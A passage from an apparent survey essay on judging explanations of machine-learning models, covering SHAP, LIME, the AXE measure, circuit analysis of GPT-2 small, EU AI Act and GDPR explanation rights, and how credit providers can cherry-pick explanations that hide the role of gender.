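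That check may not be enough. Schuster and Boge consider SHAP and LIME prone to different kinds of error, but both methods run the model on altered inputs. If the model behaves unusually on those inputs, both methods may be wrong, possibly in the same way. A user needs to know which assumptions the methods share before counting their agreement as evidence.

Requiring methods to agree could also count against correct explanations. For the bank that scores applicants by credit history alone, the interventional and observational values disagreed, but each answered someone's question. Schuster and Boge, who call their position strongly pluralist, avoid this problem by comparing only methods with the same goal. But a user whose goal is "to explain this decision" can't tell whether these two methods should agree until she decides which question she is asking.

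The second requirement depends just as much on what counts as a similar model. When two features are always equal, the models f(x) = x1 and g(x) = x2 give identical outputs on all the data. If similarity depends only on outputs, which is the model assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised, a method that explains f and g differently fails the requirement. If similarity also depends on how the models compute their outputs, the method may pass. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs is usually enough, but they allow for measures that take a model's architecture into account.

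Their study is conceptual and presents no new data. They say that earlier research shows only that explanations are less trustworthy when they fail these requirements, and that researchers still need to find out how closely meeting them correlates with correctness.

### Telling equally accurate models apart

Explanations could help an organisation choose between models that perform equally well, provided that they bring out how the models differ. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose three principles for judging feature attributions in this setting, where a Rashomon set is a group of models with similar predictions:

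- **Local contextualisation.** The explanation should depend on the individual case.
- **Model relativism.** If two models in the set work differently, a good score should require different explanations.
- **On-manifold evaluation.** The score should depend only on how the model treats inputs like those in the data.

Some existing measures fail the second principle. Suppose one linear model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two features, and another has weights of 0.5 and 0.3. A measure that checks only whether an attribution ranks the features correctly and gives them the right signs will score the same attribution equally for both models, although the first feature matters relatively less in the second model.

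Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE. It takes the feature that an explanation ranks highest, finds the people in the data most similar to the applicant on that feature alone, and uses the model's decisions for those people to predict its decision for the applicant. AXE repeats this for everyone in the data, and the explanations' score is the share of correct predictions. A variant uses the top two or more features.

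Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models designed to hide discrimination. Each model decided by race or gender for realistic inputs but used a harmless feature for the unrealistic inputs that SHAP or LIME generates, so these methods reported the harmless feature as the most important. For a credit model that produced misleading LIME explanations, AXE gave a score of 1.00 to explanations that named gender and 0.68 to those that named the harmless feature. It ranked the correct explanations first for all ten models. The researchers also compared AXE with two measures that alter an input and record how much the output changes. The measure that alters the features ranked most important failed for three of the ten models, and the one that alters those ranked least important failed for seven.

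The design of the test favours AXE. One protected feature determined each model's decisions on realistic inputs, so that feature would predict them almost perfectly. The explanations were also artificial, with only one feature marked as important in each. The experiment shows that the disguise can defeat measures that depend on altered inputs, but it doesn't show that AXE would be as reliable for models that combine many features.

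AXE has more difficulty with correlated features. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose x1 is above average, and x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. If both follow a normal distribution, the best prediction from x2 alone is right for about 80% of applicants, so an explanation that names x1 still scores higher. But if the two features are always equal, AXE gives x1 and x2 the same score, whichever one the model uses. AXE uses only the model's decisions on the data, so it cannot distinguish two models that make identical decisions on that data. Rawal and colleagues claim only that it can distinguish models whose predictions differ.

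The third principle also favours some users over others. It is the same as the main argument for observational Shapley values, that behaviour on unrealistic inputs should not affect an explanation. This is reasonable for an auditor asking how the bank treats its present customers. But if the bank expands into a country with a different population, inputs that were unrealistic may become common, and the disguised model's decisions may then depend on the other feature. Someone who must approve the expansion needs an explanation that covers those inputs too.

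### Stating what the conclusion depends on

A criterion that several explanations pass can still be useful if whoever presents one of them admits this. In their paper on disclosing assumptions, Lin and Liu ask researchers who study the inside of networks to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim.
2. If so, name the strategy that is supposed to establish it.
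3. List the assumptions behind it in a numbered section, with reasons for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show what happens if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

They apply this to a study by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found a circuit in GPT-2 small for completing a sentence with the right name. Wang and colleagues would have had to state three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that replacing activations does not switch on a parallel pathway, and that the measure of success captures the behaviour. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues later showed that the second assumption can fail when researchers replace only part of an activation. If it fails, the evidence no longer supports the claim that the model normally uses this circuit, but intervening on the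 circuit still changes the answer.

Lin and Liu mainly object that researchers treat a good test score as if it established the cause. In their sample of ten papers, five did this outright and three did it in part. In the larger sample of 30, the count was 19 or 26, depending on how they resolved disagreements between coders. Their remedy is a section disclosing a paper's causal assumptions. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where disclosure has made it normal to judge causal claims by their stated assumptions, though it has not ended disputes about causes. They recognise that these sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for this.

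*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the whole equivalence class when they know that several explanations fit. With limited data, this means every explanation the evidence does not rule out, along with the uncertainty. The class is sometimes easy to describe. In the network whose output follows the majority of A, B and C, "any two of the three" covers all the smallest circuits that carry the output. But a list of 45,543 interpretations of an XOR network would not be useful, so researchers would have to report what the interpretations have in common. They could miss this if they looked only for shared parts. For example, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} have no node in common, but each contains at least one of A and B.

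Some users don't need to choose one explanation from the class. If every explanation that fits the evidence implies that a refused applicant should first pay off her debts, she can do so without knowing which one is right. If they imply different steps, showing her only one would give her false confidence.

### Which criteria need an application

An explanation that would have been the same for any model contains no information about this one, so it is unacceptable for any purpose. A score has to be higher than the method would have reached if the claim were false, so the right comparison depends on the claim. Whoever offers the explanation also has to state its assumptions and which alternatives remain. These requirements apply to both the applicant's and the auditor's explanations, so accepting premise 3 does not mean accepting whatever explanation someone finds convenient.

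The other criteria are incomplete until someone makes a choice based on the application. An interested party could make that choice in its own favour, so users need to see it along with the result.

| Criterion | What it rules out | What the application must supply | How several explanations can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the model | explanations that stay the same for clearly different models | nothing | many different explanations depend on the model |
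| Beating a randomised network, or another case where the claim is false | scores that the method would reach anyway | nothing beyond the claim | explanations with equal scores get equal p-values |
| Stating assumptions, or reporting the equivalence class | claims that go beyond the evidence | nothing | the report includes all of them |
| Success at the job | explanations that do not help | a task and a measure of success | two steering vectors work equally well |
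| Predicting changed behaviour | explanations that give wrong or no predictions | the changes that matter | different mechanisms produce the same outputs |
| Simplicity | explanations longer than they need to be | a vocabulary and a cost for length | the network contains identical pathways |
| Agreement between methods | results peculiar to one method | a question precise enough for the methods to share | separate groups of methods agree on different answers |
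| Predicting decisions from the top features (AXE) | attributions that name uninformative features | a decision to ignore unrealistic inputs | two features are always equal |

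## When an audit requires one answer

A researcher can report several explanations of one model, but an auditor has to approve or reject a bank's credit model, and a second auditor who examines the same model should reach the same verdict. The auditor also relies on an explanation that usually comes from the bank, which wants its model approved. If the purpose of the explanation doesn't determine every assumption, two honest auditors may choose different assumptions, and a bank may choose the ones that favour it.

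### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, provides for explanations to two kinds of reader. One is the authorities, for whom providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, must prepare technical documentation. Point 2 of *Annex IV* requires this documentation to include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the technical measures that people need to interpret the outputs. Leaseurope, an association of the leasing industry, notes that systems that judge people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

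Suppose a bank refuses a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, and the applicant thinks the refusal harms her fundamental rights. Article 86 of the Act entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The bank must provide them because it uses the system, even if another company developed it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It did not change the wording of either provision, but it postponed the documentation duties. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under EU product law. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment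 did not postpone Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply only from December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives a similar right to people subject to fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that right includes. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

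The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the system used, and telling her how far a change in those data would have changed the result may be sufficient. The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The rest of the ruling excludes, at least for her, the simplest realist answer, which is that the full computation is the explanation.

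An expert appointed by a court in Vienna wanted the customer to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's explanation. The Court of Justice ruled that a company which considers such information a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

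The authority and the affected customer should therefore receive different content. The authority needs a general account of the system, which the provider writes before any customer applies. The customer needs a short account of her own case, mainly so that she can contest the decision. The law is consistent with premise 3 here, because under both the purpose determines what an explanation must contain. But the law doesn't specify which of several accurate explanations to choose for a given purpose.

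### Whether two analysts would file the same statement

A provider could use circuits to document a model's general logic, although Annex IV doesn't mention them. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint of August 2026, Ajay Pravin Mahale tested whether two competent analysts documenting a model this way would file the same statement. The model was GPT-2 small, which had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name.

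Mahale identified seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- how the search scores connections
- how to ablate them
- which altered prompts supply the replacement activations
- how to measure a circuit's success
- which threshold determines its size
- which wording of the prompts to use
- which random sample of prompts to draw

Every option came from published code. Combining them gave 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. More than half of these produced no circuit that met the threshold. The other 7,561 did, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement for the overseer about where in the network it mainly lies and how large it is.

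The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. A second program generated statements for the affected person, which began with the part of the input that mattered. Even in the simplest version, with only two possible statements, they differed in 39.5% of pairs.

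Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts made one of the choices the same way, or if their circuits were the same size.

| What the analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| nothing | 73.2% |
| the measure of success | 59.4% |
| the method of ablation | 70.1% |
| the sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| the size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| the size of the circuit, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |

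Some of this disagreement fits the weak reading, because analysts who use different measures of success, such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, are asking different questions. This does little to help an authority that has asked for "the general logic" and receives two incompatible accounts. Most of the disagreement also remains when analysts use the same measure.

Circuit size matters more than any of the seven choices, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. But size is a result of the analysis, and analysts who agree on a threshold may still get circuits of different sizes. The searches detect something about the network, since the circuits they found gave different statements in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of equal size.

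### A criterion for filing

Mahale proposes a rule for when such evidence is fit to file. The provider declares all the specifications that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and runs them. Let π* be the share of specifications that give the most common statement, and let α be the disagreement that the authority will tolerate. The provider may file the statement if

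π* ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a provider declares ten specifications, of which eight give "early layers" and two give "late layers". Then π* is 0.8, so the statement passes if the tolerance α is 0.2 and fails if α is 0.1. For GPT-2 small, π* was 0.411, well below the 0.8 needed even when α is 0.2.

The statement passed at a tolerance of 0.2, but auditors could still disagree often. Ten specifications make 45 pairs, and 8 × 2 = 16 of them contain one "early" and one "late". Two auditors who picked different specifications at random would therefore contradict each other 36% of the time.

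A provider can also influence π* by choosing which specifications to include. If there were twelve defensible ones and four gave "late layers", π* would be 8/12, or 0.67, and the statement would fail. The provider could raise π* to 0.8 by leaving out two of those four. Requiring a citation for each option keeps out invented methods, but it doesn't make the provider include every published one.

The result for GPT-2 small comes from one model and one task, in a preprint by a single author. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered a plan to repeat the study on a small Pythia model but had not run it. The threshold rejected 78% of the specifications that measured success by sufficiency but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The 73.2% figure describes this set of specifications. Real auditors do not choose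 their settings at random, and they might agree more often because they share habits or training.

The statements are also crude. They give a circuit's location and size but not its method for selecting the right name, so two analysts could file different statements and still agree about that method.

### Whether the circuits work alike

On the Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections performed the same function. If that were also true of GPT-2 small, the different statements might be harmless variants of one explanation. To find out, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same examples. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

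Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale changed the search itself. Their circuits also differed in quality. The circuits in the larger Pythia models kept most of the model's accuracy, but a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections. Accuracy was as low as 51% among small circuits, and circuits that barely perform the task have little in common to detect.

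Large circuits reached 95% accuracy, and pairs of them agreed on up to 92% of examples. Kappa was still below 0.05, because two unrelated circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of examples by chance. At that level of accuracy, kappa mostly reflects whether the few errors fall on the same examples. Two circuits could share the main mechanism and still have a low kappa if they lack different minor parts of it. The GPT-2 result therefore does not refute the Pythia one, but it does mean that a provider cannot assume its circuit is equivalent to an auditor's and would have to test both on the same examples.

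### How a provider can choose a flattering explanation

About 44% of the specifications for GPT-2 small attributed the behaviour to late layers. A provider that preferred this explanation could file any of these circuits and cite published work for every setting. Few companies care which layers they report to an authority, but many would care whether an explanation mentions gender.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender, Bob, who refuses a loan to Alice. He tells her that she would have been accepted if she had earned up to €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. Bob has said he prefers explanations that change the fewest features, and by that criterion he should have given her the second explanation.

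Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the provider's real criterion. Both explanations in Alice's case are faithful to the model, so a faithfulness test would not reveal what Bob did.

A more careful provider would look at the available explanations before announcing a criterion. In another example from Hinns and colleagues, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan. Five changes to her application would reverse the refusal, including these two:

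| What would have to be different | Features changed | Distance from her application |
|---|---|---|
| income of €28,000, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| income of €26,000, a permanent job, and aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The distance is calculated after rescaling, so that a change of gender or type of job counts as 1, as does the largest change of income or age among the five explanations. The explanation that involves gender is the best of the five if the provider counts changed features, but the one with the permanent job is best if the provider measures distance. Researchers use both criteria. A provider that wants to hide the role of gender can choose distance after seeing the results and claim that distance was always its criterion. Hinns and colleagues call this *omittance*.

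In one test of how much an auditor could detect, the provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes but secretly avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds. Every explanation for the first ten people in the test data was consistent with the claim, but when the auditor checked 100 people, eight explanations were worse than the stated criterion allowed.

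An auditor without the seeds has even less evidence to work with. Hinns and colleagues compared the restricted search with an unrestricted one in 100 matched runs. In 25 of them, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, so by this measure the manipulated explanations looked better than the unmanipulated ones. This can happen because the search stops at the first change that works, and excluding some features can lead it to a change that involves fewer features.

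The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers some protection because Alice must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and Bob's letter doesn't reveal that gender was among them. The Court also said it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, which by itself would let Bob send the letter. The protection is weaker if the model relies on a stand-in for gender, since a list of the data used could then look harmless.

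### What a prescribed method would achieve

Regulators could limit these choices by prescribing the method. Hinns and colleagues recommend common standards for sectors such as banking. These would specify the criterion, the search method and the kinds of model allowed, and fix random seeds in advance. This would prevent a lender from choosing its criterion after seeing the explanations.

For circuits, such a standard would have to be very detailed, because fixing the most influential of the seven choices still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. It could also easily fix the wrong choice. Mahale found that the combination of ablation method and replacement prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the measure of success for only 0.7%. But of the seven choices, the measure of success had the largest effect on which statement an analyst would file.

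A regulator could get complete agreement by requiring circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections, but that agreement would not be evidence about how the network works. In Mahale's study, all 2,692 specifications that selected circuits of those sizes gave the same statement. Random circuits of those sizes also all gave one statement, so the agreement would come from the size of the circuits.

A convention can make auditors agree on an answer without making that answer a description of the whole mechanism. Suppose a standard for the small network whose output is 1 if either A or B is 1 asks for the smallest circuit that passes the usual ablation test, with ties settled alphabetically. Every auditor will file {A}, but an engineer who took A for the whole mechanism and disabled it would find that the output had not changed.

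A prescribed method makes explanations comparable, but it doesn't make them correct. Comparability is enough when the remaining differences don't matter. In the network that outputs the majority of A, B and C, a convention can select {A, B} from the three smallest circuits, and this misleads nobody if the filing describes the pair only as sufficient. But a convention does harm when it excludes an answer that someone needs. If the law prescribed interventional Shapley values for every credit model, auditors would agree, but at banks that leave age out of their models, they would all miss the other features that stand in for age.

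Providers also know in advance which test they must pass if the standard is public. If a standard required SHAP or LIME, a dishonest lender could copy the models researchers have built to hide discrimination from these methods.

### Disclosure, and tests by the other side

The authority could instead require the provider to disclose the alternatives. Under Mahale's protocol, the provider reports how many of the defensible analyses agree, so the authority does not have to decide which one is right. But if the authority reruns the declared procedure, it learns only that the procedure could have produced the filed explanation. As Hinns and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the provider disclosed everything it tried.

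Disclosure also suits an authority better than a customer, because a customer is entitled to a concise explanation and a table of 7,561 results is not concise. She might still get a short answer if the lender told her only what all the disclosed explanations have in common, or if an independent body chose one by a rule set in advance.

A test by someone with an opposing interest is useful because cherry-picking is easier to prove than to rule out. The tester can prove it by finding one explanation that ranks higher by the stated criterion, whereas ruling it out can require checking every possible explanation. If Alice could query the model, she would need to run it only once more, with her gender changed.

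Customers without access to the model can sometimes expose a false account of it. Hinns and colleagues give the example of a rule that accepts people of one gender if they earn more than €50,000 and people of the other if they do not. Suppose the lender claims to use a linear model of income and gender. The lender would have to tell some customers that they should have earned more and others that they should have earned less. In a linear model, more income always moves the score in the same direction, so two customers who compared letters with opposite advice would know that the claim was false.

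These tests have weaknesses too. An opponent who finds nothing may have searched in the wrong place. An opponent can also cherry-pick, for instance by presenting the one applicant in a million whose gender made a difference as if she were typical. And many opponents have no access to the model. The Court of Justice's answer on trade secrets helps here, since an authority or court can examine information that the customer may not see. But that answer covers handing over information and does not mention running the model.

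An opponent's test works best when both sides have agreed on a criterion beforehand. If Bob has committed to making the fewest changes, Alice can prove with one query that he broke his own rule, because her explanation changes one feature and his changes two. If he can still switch to distance as his criterion, he may be able to defend his letter. Agreeing on a criterion does not guarantee that the explanation which survives the test is the only correct one, or that it is useful to Alice. She may still need to know something that ranks low under the criterion, such as which change she could make within a year.
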